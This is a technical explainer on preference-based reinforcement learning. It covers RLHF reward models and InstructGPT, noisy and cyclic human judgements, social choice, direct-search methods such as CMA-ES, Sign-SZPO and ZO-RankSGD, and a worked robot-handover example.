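The conference abstract by Christiano and colleagues gives the share of the policy's experience that people judged as about 0.1%, rather than "less than 1%". The Atari settings put it at 0.55%, since 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover 275,000 steps of a 50-million-step run. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time and about 70 hours of simulated experience. At 1.5 seconds per clip, the 900 pairs hold 45 minutes of video, about 1% of that experience. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and found the result much less elegant.

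### The language-model version

OpenAI later used the same approach to make language models follow instructions. It built InstructGPT from GPT-3, and said that it trained ChatGPT in much the same way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the three steps used to build InstructGPT.

The process started with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate good responses that contractors wrote for about 13,000 prompts. The later steps therefore began with a policy whose outputs were already worth comparing, whereas the Atari policies began with random moves.

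OpenAI then trained the reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts. It took a supervised model with 6 billion parameters and replaced the final layer, which predicts the next word fragment, with one that outputs a single score $r_\phi(x, y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Labellers ranked $K$ responses at a time, and the loss averages over every pair that a ranking implies:

$$L(\phi) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \, \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{r_\phi(x, y_l) - r_\phi(x, y_w)}} \Big]$$

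In each pair, $y_w$ is the response that the labeller ranked higher and $y_l$ is the other one. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the model overfitted after a single pass, because the same response appeared in several closely related comparisons. Keeping all the pairs from one ranking in the same training batch prevented this overfitting. It also saved computation, because the model processed each response only once.

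Finally, the policy wrote responses to 31,000 prompts without any human labels, and PPO trained it on the reward model's scores. The central part of its objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D, \; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ r_\phi(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the supervised model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy's output distribution has moved from the old one, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. A response that is now ten times as likely as before incurs a penalty of $2.3\beta$, so it needs at least that much extra reward to be worthwhile. One reason for the penalty, according to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), is that it keeps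 the policy's responses similar to those on which the reward model was trained. OpenAI used the penalty to limit overoptimisation, and also mixed in some ordinary text prediction because the models had become worse at some standard language tests.

Wang and colleagues show that the gradient of this objective is the average of the bracket multiplied by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. A response therefore becomes more likely if its reward exceeds its penalty. In practice, algorithms first subtract a typical value from this difference, so that only better-than-usual responses become more likely. PPO estimates this value with another network, so it holds four models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value model.

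Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's responses to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. The reward model also worked for people whose rankings it hadn't been trained on. OpenAI split its labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the new group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

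### How current pipelines differ

Learning from preferences is now one of several training stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists the usual order as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the outcome. The program might compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run tests on code, so these tasks don't need a learned reward model. *PaperGym* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the dominant form of training for reasoning.

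Open-ended writing has no such test. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that preference models apply broadly but are opaque and require preference data, while automatic checks are reliable but cover only some tasks. Rubrics are a compromise. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a rubric divides quality into explicit criteria, a language model assesses each one, and a program combines the results into a single reward. The optimisation step is much the same whichever of these supplies the reward.

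The balance between stages has changed too. According to Lambert, Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1 instead had a long stage of training on checkable reasoning problems and used preference reward models only in the final stage. Several 2026 models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, were each made by distilling about ten specialist models into one, after each specialist had gone through its own supervised and reinforcement learning stages. Some developers use direct preference optimisation instead of a separate reward model.

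### The handover robot's reward model

The person in the handover example ranked the candidates 1, 2, 3, 4, which implies six pairs. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of speed and height, $r(x) = w \cdot x$, and that both weights start at zero, so the model predicts a coin toss for every pair. If $d$ is the winner's parameters minus the loser's, the log-likelihood of the six answers and its gradient are

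$$\ell(w) = \sum_d \log P_d, \qquad \nabla \ell(w) = \sum_d (1 - P_d)\, d, \qquad P_d = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot d}}$$

Each pair moves the weights in the direction of its difference, and moves them more if the model gave the answer a low probability. At the start every $P_d$ is ½, so the gradient is half the sum of the differences.

| Pair | Difference in speed | Difference in height | Probability after fitting |
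|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 80% |
| 1 over 3 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 87% |
| 1 over 4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 92% |
| 2 over 3 | 1.2 | −1.6 | 62% |
| 2 over 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 74% |
| 3 over 4 | −0.3 | 1.8 | 64% |
| Sum | 5.7 | 3.5 | |

Half of (5.7, 3.5) is (2.85, 1.75), so the model first gives positive weight to both speed and height, with more on speed. A single step in this direction puts all four candidates in the right order.

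With further steps, though, the weights would grow without limit, because once they reproduce the whole ranking, doubling them always makes the answers more likely. Designers prevent this by penalising large weights, as Christiano and colleagues did in their networks. With a penalty of $\frac{1}{2} \lVert w \rVert^2$, the fit converges to $w \approx (1.06, 0.50)$ and gives the probabilities in the last column.

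Splitting the ranking into pairs slightly exaggerates the evidence because it treats one judgement as six independent ones. The Plackett-Luce model avoids this, and its first gradient would be (1.53, 1.21), which gives relatively more weight to height.

The fitted model can score a handover that the robot has never performed. For example, a fast and slightly low handover, (0.8, −0.4), scores $1.06 \times 0.8 - 0.50 \times 0.4 \approx 0.65$, between candidate 1 at about 1.3 and candidate 2 at −0.08. The model predicts a 67% probability that the person would prefer the new handover to candidate 2, and a 34% probability that they would prefer it to candidate 1.

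A CMA-ES step gives no such prediction. It only makes handovers near the mean of its new distribution more likely to be sampled next. It would almost never sample (3, 1), although the reward model scores that handover far above candidate 1.

The next step is to derive a policy from the reward model. Suppose the reference policy draws each handover's speed and height from the same round normal distribution that CMA-ES started with, centred on (0, 0). The best policy under the KL-regularised objective multiplies the reference probability of each handover by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ and rescales the result. With a linear reward, this moves the centre of the distribution to $w/\beta$.

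If $\beta = 1$, the robot's new average handover is (1.06, 0.50), somewhat faster and higher than the mean of (0.88, 0.21) that CMA-ES reached from the same ranking. If $\beta = 2$, it is only (0.53, 0.25). If $\beta = 0.1$, it is (10.6, 5.0), with a speed more than ten times as far from the default as any the person has judged. A linear reward has no maximum, so only the penalty keeps the robot from moving ever faster.

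### What the reward model buys, and what it assumes

The reward model can reuse old rankings. After a second ranking of four handovers, it would fit twelve pairs instead of six. If the designer later suspected that smoothness mattered, and the robot had recorded its movements, the old rankings could help to estimate a weight for smoothness without new ones. A policy with a completely different structure could also train on the same reward.

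This assumes that old and new answers express the same preferences. A person who gets used to the robot may come to prefer faster handovers, and the early rankings would then bias the model toward slower ones. A network with limited capacity can also fit old situations at the expense of current ones. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new labels had enough influence.

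Because the reward model can score behaviour that nobody has judged, the policy can train on far more behaviour than anyone could watch. The scores depend on the model having a suitable form. If the person likes speed only up to a point, no choice of $w$ can represent that, and the model will keep giving faster handovers higher scores. A neural network can represent a preference that peaks at a certain speed, but it needs comparisons on both sides of the peak. Any model that gives each behaviour a single score also assumes that preferences are consistent, so it can't represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

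A reward for each step can show which part of a rollout was good, whereas a single rank covers the whole movement. Suppose candidate 2 reached out smoothly but let go too early. Early releases would appear in many losing clips, while smooth reaches would appear in winning clips too. The network can lower its loss by giving the release a low reward and the reach a high one, and a policy gradient can then change the release without changing the reach.

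Nobody judged the individual steps, so dividing a clip's value among them assumes that the value is the sum of the steps' values. Christiano and colleagues note that their formula treats the person as indifferent to when things happen within a clip. A handover that is pleasant because it speeds up and then slows down would be hard to score this way unless each observation included enough of the recent movement.

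Training for language models mostly loses this advantage. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward model scores only the last token (word fragment) of a response, while the KL penalty applies to every token. PPO's value model then has to estimate which tokens helped. Group relative policy optimisation, a popular method for reasoning, has no value model and, as *PaperGym* points out, treats all tokens in a response alike. Process reward models score each step of an argument, but according to Lambert they need labels for individual steps, which a ranking of whole responses doesn't provide.

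## What happens when outcomes are random and judges disagree?

The person in the handover example ranked four movements, but the robot has to choose between policies. The same policy may pass the cup smoothly on one attempt and fumble it on the next, so a single ranking can put a good policy last through bad luck. More rollouts of each policy usually correct this mistake.

Extra comparisons don't help when a policy is better on average but loses most of its comparisons. Zhang and Ying give an example in *Sign-SZPO* (2026). One policy earns a reward of 1 on every run. The other earns 2 on a quarter of its runs, and on the rest it has a 20% chance of earning 5 and otherwise earns nothing. The second policy averages 1.25, but a judge who always picks the better run prefers it only 40% of the time, so extra comparisons would increase confidence in the worse policy.

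A "better" policy can therefore be one with a higher expected return or one that wins most comparisons. A search based only on rankings of single rollouts favors the second kind.

### Majority preferences can form a cycle

Suppose three handover policies each produce three kinds of rollout equally often, and a perfectly consistent judge would score the rollouts from 1 to 9.

| Policy | Scores of its rollouts | Policy it usually beats |
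|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | B, in 5 of 9 pairings |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | C, in 5 of 9 pairings |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | A, in 5 of 9 pairings |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even though the judge never makes a mistake and all three policies average 5.

Disagreement between judges can have the same effect without any randomness. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) give a classic example in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. In it, a third of people rank three responses 1, 2, 3, another third rank them 2, 3, 1, and the rest rank them 3, 1, 2. Two-thirds then prefer response 1 to response 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1.

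Social choice theory, the study of voting rules, has terms for weaker senses of "best" that still apply in such cases. A fourth handover policy, D, that always drops the cup would lose to the other three.

- A Condorcet winner beats every other option in a majority of comparisons. Here there isn't one.
- The Smith set is the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. Here it contains A, B and C.
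- The Copeland ranking orders options by how many others they beat. A, B and C beat two each and D beats none, so the first three tie for the top.

A Copeland ranking can't form a cycle because it compares counts, and it always places the Smith set above all other policies. But adding or removing a policy can change the order of the others.

There can be a clear winner despite a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which one narrowly beats the other three, which form a cycle. They estimated by simulation that about 6% of the possible ways to divide opinion over three responses lead to a cycle. They also proved that a cycle among some of the responses becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, if at least three judges rank them independently and no response is overwhelmingly more popular than another. The proof doesn't give a usable probability of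 a cycle for a CMA-ES population of ten.

### A race before each ranking

CMA-ES needs a ranking of its candidates even when the evidence is noisy or cyclic. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues obtain this ranking by racing the candidates against each other before every update.

All the candidates in the population perform one rollout, then another, and so on. After $n$ rollouts each, the race compares every rollout of policy $i$ with every rollout of policy $j$. The share that $i$ wins, $\hat S_{ij}$, estimates the probability that $i$ beats $j$, and two rollouts that the judge can't compare count as half a win each. The race then puts a confidence interval around this share:

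$$\hat S_{ij} \pm \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n} \ln \frac{2K^2 n_{\max}}{\delta}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of policies, $n_{\max}$ is the maximum number of rollouts per policy, and $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of a wrong result. When the whole interval lies above ½, the race counts a win for $i$. It selects a policy once enough rivals are certain to rank below it, and discards a policy once too many are certain to rank above it. The race ends when every policy has been selected or discarded, or when it reaches the rollout cap. CMA-ES then receives the candidates in order of their proven wins and updates its distribution as usual.

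If the cap is high enough and no two policies are exactly equal, the selected policies are the top of the Copeland ranking with probability at least $1 - \delta$. They include the whole Smith set if it fits, and otherwise all belong to it.

The number of rollouts depends mainly on the closest contest. Let $\Delta_i$ be the smallest distance from ½ among policy $i$'s chances of beating its rivals. Busa-Fekete and colleagues give the bound

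$$n_i = \left\lceil \frac{1}{4\Delta_i^2} \ln \frac{2K^2 n_{\max}}{\delta} \right\rceil$$

With ten policies, a cap of 300 rollouts and an error probability of 0.05, the logarithm is about 14.0. A margin of 0.2, which means the better policy wins 70% of the time, requires 88 rollouts per policy. A margin of 0.1 requires 350, which is above the cap, so the race could end undecided.

Even these figures look too low. After 88 rollouts, the confidence interval still extends 0.28 to either side of the estimate, so for a policy with 70% of the wins it includes ½. It would typically exclude ½ after 175 rollouts, and guaranteeing this even with an unlucky estimate would take 700.

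| Better policy's share of wins | Rollouts per policy in the published bound | Rollouts until the interval typically clears ½ | Comparisons for one pair at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 39 | 78 | 6,084 |
| 70% | 88 | 175 | 30,625 |
| 60% | 350 | 700 | 490,000 |

The numbers in the last column are so large because the race compares every rollout of one policy with every rollout of the other. Even with the published figure of 88 rollouts per policy, one pair requires 88² = 7,744 comparisons, and ten policies form 45 pairs.

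Human judges could skip most of these comparisons. The 7,744 comparisons involve only 176 different rollouts, so their confidence interval is no narrower than that of 88 comparisons that use each rollout once. If one policy wins 70% of the time, 175 such comparisons would typically be enough. But if all 45 pairs were that close, one CMA-ES update would still take 7,875 comparisons. The pairs also become closer as the search narrows, and halving the margin quadruples the number of rollouts needed.

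### Tests with programmed judges

Busa-Fekete and colleagues first tested the race without any policies. A computer drew numbers from ten random distributions, and the race had to find the five with the highest means by checking only which of two numbers was larger. In 1,000 repetitions at each level of difficulty, it needed significantly fewer samples than a standard race using the numbers themselves, and it was usually at least as accurate. The standard race had to allow for values across a wide range, eight units in the test with normal distributions, whereas a share of wins always lies between 0 and 1.

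They then tried the full method on simulated cancer patients. Each month for six months, a policy chose a drug dose based on the patient's tumour size and toxicity level. A higher dose shrank the tumour but made the patient sicker. The existing numerical reward for this problem included an arbitrary penalty of 60 points for a death.

The preferences came from a programmed rule, not from doctors or other people. The rule ranked any patient who survived above any who died, and treated two deaths as incomparable. If both patients survived, it ranked one above the other only if that patient did at least as well on both peak toxicity and final tumour size.

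CMA-ES used seven candidates per iteration and 10,000 simulated treatments in total. The races had a permitted error probability of 20%, much higher than the theory allows. The cap started at three rollouts per policy, too few to prove any win, and could rise to 100. Busa-Fekete and colleagues suspect that near-certainty isn't necessary at each step, because later iterations can undo a bad selection.

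No other method tested gave both smaller tumours and lower toxicity. For about the first 4,000 treatments in training, the two preference-based methods kept more patients alive than the methods that used the numerical reward. On a version with fewer deaths, these two methods had the best survival rates but earned no more numerical reward than random or constant doses. This supports the view that the reward formula described the goal poorly, although a judge that always puts survival first would be expected to favour policies with high survival. The policy also had very few parameters, and the judge's answers were free.

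### A majority vote on one small step

Sign-SZPO (sign stochastic zeroth-order policy optimisation) tests random shifts of the policy's parameters, as Zhang and Ying's earlier method does. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the shifted policy is

$$\theta' = \theta + \rho v, \qquad v \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

where $\rho$ sets the size of the shift. Each policy performs $D$ rollouts, and a judge decides which batch was better on average. After $N$ such comparisons, the algorithm steps towards the shift if it won the vote and away from it if it lost:

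$$\theta \leftarrow \theta \pm \alpha v$$

For a small shift, the change in expected return is approximately $\rho$ times the inner product of $v$ and the policy gradient. So if the shifted policy is better, $v$ points at least slightly along the gradient, and if it is worse, $-v$ does. Most of any random direction is perpendicular to the gradient, but the perpendicular parts tend to cancel over many updates while the parts along the gradient add up.

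The earlier method needed a link function because it also used the size of each majority. If one shift wins 60% of the votes and another wins 90%, the second advantage is 5.4 times as large as the first under a logistic link, but four times as large under a linear link. Sign-SZPO uses only the winner's identity, so it doesn't matter which link is right. The method still assumes that the link is smooth and symmetric, and that a larger advantage in return always wins a larger share of votes.

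For a policy picked at random from those visited during training, with more weight on early ones, Zhang and Ying bound the expected length of the remaining gradient by

$$\sqrt{d} \cdot \tilde{O}\!\left( \sqrt{\frac{H}{T}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma'(0)}\, N^{1/4}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon^*_D} \right)$$

The symbol $\tilde O$ omits constant and logarithmic factors, $d$ is the number of parameters and $H$ is the number of steps in a rollout. The bound assumes a well-chosen shift size. Under that assumption, the search approaches a point where small changes stop helping, which may be only a local optimum.

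The term with $T$, the number of updates, is the ordinary cost of searching without derivatives. Four times as many updates halve it.

The term with $N$ is the error from a limited number of votes. Halving it takes 16 times as many votes. The slope of the link function at zero, $\sigma'(0)$, measures how well judges notice small differences, so better judges reduce the error.

The last term comes from random outcomes, and neither more updates nor more votes can remove it. Roughly, $\varepsilon^*_D$ is the gap in expected return that two policies need before comparisons of $D$ rollouts reliably favour the better one. In the gambling example, with one rollout at a time, a judge who always picks the better run needs a gap of more than 0.375, while a Bradley-Terry judge needs only 0.277. With a linear link, any gap is enough, because the expected share of votes depends only on the average difference.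 A judge who never makes mistakes about single runs can therefore be worse at identifying the better policy than one who sometimes does.

Larger batches also reduce this term, since averages vary less than single runs. But a person would then have to watch, say, 20 handovers by each policy and judge their average quality.

### What the Sign-SZPO experiments show

Zhang and Ying trained neural networks with about 6,000 parameters to control two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Every method started from a policy that imitated an expert. Sign-SZPO made 1,000 updates, each based on one pair of rollouts. For each pair, 101 simulated judges voted, for a total of 101,000 votes. The judges used either a logistic or a linear link, while the methods that needed a link always assumed a logistic one. The table gives the average final return over 50 runs.

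| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| Zhang and Ying's earlier method | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Simple evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Online direct preference optimisation | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model and PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

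The earlier method did slightly better than Sign-SZPO when the assumed link was right. When the link was wrong, the earlier method lost 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO lost fewer than 50 on each. This is good evidence that using only the sign protects against a wrong link.

The experiment is weaker evidence against reward models in general. The reward model did almost as badly with the correct link, so the link can't explain its failure. It learned only from rollouts collected before policy training began, without the new labels during training that Christiano and colleagues relied on. The evolution strategy was also much simpler than CMA-ES. It changed the policy at random and kept whichever version the judges preferred.

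The robots' movements were mostly deterministic, so one pair of rollouts could show which policy was better. Zhang and Ying also tested a small grid world in which a disturbance could replace the agent's chosen move. There, Sign-SZPO did about as well as the best alternatives when the judges followed a logistic model and better than most when they followed a linear one, but every method collected 1,000 rollouts between updates.

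### How a reward model deals with bad luck

In the gambling example, a reward model could learn separate scores for runs worth 0, 1, 2 and 5. Training would then favour the policy that gambles, because its average score is higher, even though it loses most direct comparisons. The model also pools noisy answers from all its training data, so judges don't have to compare the same two policies dozens of times.

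For this to work, the model has to learn the distances between scores, which it infers from how consistently judges choose. If a judge always picks the better run, the choices show only the order of the runs. Scores of 0, 3, 4 and 5 would fit those choices just as well, but would make the safe policy look better.

The wrong link function also distorts the distances between scores. Suppose a judge with a linear link prefers a run worth 1 to a run worth 0 in 60% of comparisons, and a run worth 5 to a run worth 1 in 90%. A logistic model fitted to those two results would give the three runs scores of 0, 0.41 and 2.60. By the true values, giving up a certain 1 for a gamble that yields either 5 or 0 is worthwhile only if the chance of 5 is above 20%. By the learned scores, it would look worthwhile above 16%, so the policy would take some bad gambles.

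The order of the fitted scores is more robust than the distances between them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley-Terry fit still ranks options by their average value if the random part of people's judgements has the same distribution for every option. The proof assumes unlimited, evenly spread comparisons and a model that can give each option any score. Under those conditions, the fit would still rank options correctly for a judge with a probit link. The distances would still matter when outcomes are random, or when training weighs the reward against a KL penalty.

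Judges' answers may have no stable link to the outcomes they compare. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a study of how people give preferences, treats their answers as survey measurements, which depend partly on the interface used to collect them.

### When judges don't share one reward

If judges want different things, a single reward may not fit them all. Liu and colleagues proved that a reward can match every majority preference only if those preferences contain no cycle. For the three groups that rank responses in rotation, a Bradley-Terry model must give all three responses the same score because the rankings are symmetric. It then predicts a 50% vote for each pair, although the true majorities are 67%. A Copeland ranking also ties the three responses, so a race can't pick a winner either.

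Nash learning from human feedback trains a network to predict which of two responses people prefer, rather than to score each one. It then looks for a policy that no other policy beats in a majority of comparisons. In the symmetrical cycle, that policy gives each response a third of the time. However, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that with early models of this kind, the computation needed to rank a set of responses grows with the square of their number.

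Even without a cycle, the reward model's top option can differ from the majority's. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when judges differ, a Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons an option wins against each of the others. Suppose 60% of people rank handovers fast, medium, slow, and 40% rank them medium, slow, fast. The fast handover beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, so it is the Condorcet winner and comes top of the Copeland ranking. But its Borda count is only 60%, while the medium handover gets 40% against fast and 100% against slow, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore ranks the medium handover first.

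Medium may well be the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the choice depends on which handovers the robot showed. Without the slow one, the same people's rankings would produce a reward model that gives fast the highest score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also found the effect of mixed goals in a public data set for training chatbots. People had judged half of the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, but the reward model's input didn't indicate which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgements. They also trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer. Using the low end of that range cut the rate to 13%, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

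Comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe a population in which 70% slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. If each person in the majority gains 1 from the option they prefer and each person in the minority loses 10 from it, the average effect is a loss of 2.3, but that option still wins about 51% of noisy comparisons. A reward model would score it higher, and it would also win a majority vote in direct search. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the option with the highest average value from anonymous comparisons, no matter how many it receives.

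Majority votes do identify that option if tastes are spread symmetrically around the average. Aouad and colleagues used this to replace the usual loss for a reward model with one that counts only whether the model scores the chosen option higher. In tests with simulated people, the new loss reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8% of comparisons. Reward model training can therefore use the main idea of Sign-SZPO and still reuse old judgements.

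Another option is to find out which judges want different things. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise comparisons alone can't separate unknown types of judge, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses. Many reward-model pipelines split such rankings into unrelated pairs, which loses the information needed to tell the types apart.

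## Which approach needs fewer human judgements?

Learning from rankings requires human judgements, rollouts and computation, and a method that needs little of one can need a lot of another. Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot learned to do a backflip from only 900 comparisons, but it also needed about 70 hours of simulated experience.

Direct search ties the first two budgets together, because a rollout that nobody judges can't change the policy. A reward model separates them.

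Computing time or memory can also run out before the supply of human judgements does. Preferential Bayesian optimisation fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, to the judge's comparisons and uses it to choose the next pair. The method needs few judgements, but its computing time grows with the cube of their number. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) tests it with simulated comparisons on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a narrow, curved valley. The method processed about 850 comparisons in ten hours when the function had two parameters, and ran out of memory after 650 when it had ten.

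A count of judgements also does not show how long each one takes. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) therefore measures feedback in minutes. Comparisons took people longer than simple labels, but after 20 minutes of feedback every method that used comparisons performed considerably better than the one that used labels.

### How much a ranking can carry

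A set of $m$ rollouts has $m!$ possible orders, so a ranking carries at most $\log_2 m!$ bits. The limit is 1 bit for two rollouts, 4.6 for four, 6.9 for five and 21.8 for ten. A choice of only the best of ten carries at most 3.3 bits.

A ranking reaches these limits only if every order was equally likely beforehand and the judge makes no mistakes. Mistakes greatly reduce the information in a judgement. If a judge picks the better of two rollouts 90% of the time, the answer carries at most 0.53 bits. At 60% the limit is 0.03 bits, and at 51% it is 0.0003. Candidates look alike late in a search, so judgements made then usually carry the least information.

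Halving the distance to the best policy in each of ten parameters takes about ten bits, one for each parameter. At the best rate that Hansen gives, CMA-ES needs about 28 rollouts to do this. Perfect rankings of those rollouts in groups of ten could provide about 61 bits, so by this rough comparison there is room to improve on CMA-ES even without a reward model.

### The limits of search by comparison

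Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, proved how quickly a search can improve if it learns only from comparisons. They assume that the shortfall $f$ from the best possible result forms a smooth bowl in $n$ parameters. A judge compares two settings, $x$ and $y$, and picks the better one with probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{2} + \min\left\{\delta,\; c\,\lvert f(x) - f(y)\rvert^{\kappa - 1}\right\}$$

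The exponent $\kappa$ describes how the judge's reliability changes as the difference between the settings shrinks. With $\kappa = 1$, the judge is equally reliable however small the difference. With $\kappa = 2$, the judge's advantage over a coin toss shrinks in proportion to the difference. The probit model has $\kappa = 2$, and so does Bradley-Terry, because its curve has a steady slope around zero.

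The table shows how the shortfall depends on the number of comparisons, $T$, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last column is for an algorithm by Jamieson and colleagues that adjusts one parameter at a time.

| Judge | Limit for any method | Their algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Equally reliable at any distance ($\kappa = 1$) | $e^{-T/n}$ | $e^{-\sqrt{T/n}}$ |
| Less reliable as settings get closer ($\kappa = 2$) | $\sqrt{n/T}$ | $\sqrt{n^3/T}$ |

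For the more realistic judge, halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons. Noisy numerical scores do no better, since the same limit of $\sqrt{n/T}$ applies to them. Noisy measurements of the gradient would be more useful, because the shortfall would then shrink as $1/T$, and halving it would take only twice as many measurements.

The theorem's limit applies to both direct search and methods that fit a model. But the proof allows comparisons only within a small region containing the best setting, and that region shrinks as $T$ grows. This resembles CMA-ES late in a run, when all its candidates are close together.

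A reward model can also learn from pairs that are far apart and easy to judge. For example, it could infer someone's ideal handover speed from comparisons of handovers that are obviously too fast or too slow. If the model has the right form, its parameter errors typically shrink as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ comparisons. Near a smooth peak, the shortfall in reward grows with the square of the error, so it falls as $1/T$. If the model has the wrong form, the advantage of learning from easy pairs disappears.

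### A search direction from every pair

Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, describe a direct search method that takes more from each ranking than CMA-ES does. They call it ZO-RankSGD, where "ZO" stands for "zeroth-order", meaning without derivatives. It makes $m$ random shifts $\xi_i$ to the policy's parameters $\theta$, and the judge ranks the shifted policies $\theta + \rho \xi_i$. For every pair whose order the ranking gives, the algorithm subtracts the loser's shift from the winner's. It then averages the results and moves the policy in that direction:

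$$\hat g = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{i \succ j} (\xi_i - \xi_j), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \hat g$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of pairs and $\eta$ sets the step size. In a full ranking of $m$ candidates, the $i$th best has weight $m + 1 - 2i$ in the sum. Four candidates get weights of 3, 1, −1 and −3, so the worst has as much influence as the best, in the opposite direction. The mean update in CMA-ES uses only the better half of the candidates.

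Tang and colleagues proved that after $T$ rankings, the shortest gradient along the search path has an expected length of order $\sqrt{d/T}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. Reaching the same bound with four times as many parameters therefore takes about four times as many rankings.

The proof assumes that the objective is smooth and that no ranking contains a mistake. It also requires smaller shifts as $T$ grows, which makes the candidates harder to tell apart. Tang and colleagues advise keeping the shifts large enough for people to see the differences, so a search with human judges may not achieve the theoretical rate.

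The judge can also rank only the top $k$ of $m$ candidates, which orders $km - k(k+1)/2$ pairs. Ranking all of ten gives 45 pairs, and picking the best of 100 gives 99. But those 99 pairs all have the same winner, so any irrelevant feature of that winner affects all of them. In the bound on the estimate's noise, one term scales as $d/(km)$ and another as $d/k$, so adding candidates reduces only the first. In tests on two functions with 100 parameters, fully ranking ten candidates did better than picking the best of 100, with a tenth of the evaluations per ranking.

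To see the size of the effect, suppose the objective is a straight slope and the judge makes no mistakes. The last column below shows the square of the average move up the slope, divided by the variance of the move in each sideways direction.

| Judge's task | Rollouts | Maximum information | Signal relative to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two | 2 | 1.0 bits | 0.6 |
| Rank five | 5 | 6.9 bits | 3.2 |
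| Pick the best of 100 | 100 | 6.6 bits | 6.4 |
| Rank ten | 10 | 21.8 bits | 7.8 |

With the same ranking of ten, the default mean update in CMA-ES scores only 3.9. CMA-ES also uses the ranking to adapt its step size and the shape of its sampling distribution, but this score doesn't include those uses.

### The same first step as a reward model

In the handover example, the person ranked the candidates 1, 2, 3, 4. Weighting their speeds and heights by 3, 1, −1 and −3 gives a sum of (5.7, 3.5), or an average of (0.95, 0.58) over the six pairs. The linear reward model's first gradient step was (2.85, 1.75), which points in the same direction. CMA-ES moved its mean by (0.88, 0.21), with much less emphasis on height. It did not use candidate 4, which had the lowest hand and came last.

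The match holds for any full ranking. A linear reward model that starts with zero weights gives both options in every pair an equal chance of being preferred, so each pair has the same influence on the model's first step, as in ZO-RankSGD.

ZO-RankSGD discards each ranking after using it, while the reward-model approach keeps it as training data. A linear reward model gives the same update direction as ZO-RankSGD from the first ranking, so if it needs fewer judgements, that must be because it keeps earlier rankings.

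### Tests with error-free rankings

Tang and colleagues compared ZO-RankSGD with CMA-ES on three simulated robots, Reacher, Swimmer and HalfCheetah, using policies with 24, 18 and 108 parameters. Both methods received rankings of five rollouts. ZO-RankSGD did significantly better than CMA-ES on all three robots, and about as well as a similar method that received the rollouts' numerical rewards.

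A computer produced the rankings from the true reward, so they contained no mistakes. The comparison also put CMA-ES at a disadvantage by using a population of five, when its defaults for these policies would be 13, 12 and 18. A person could realistically rank five, so the disadvantage could also arise in practice.

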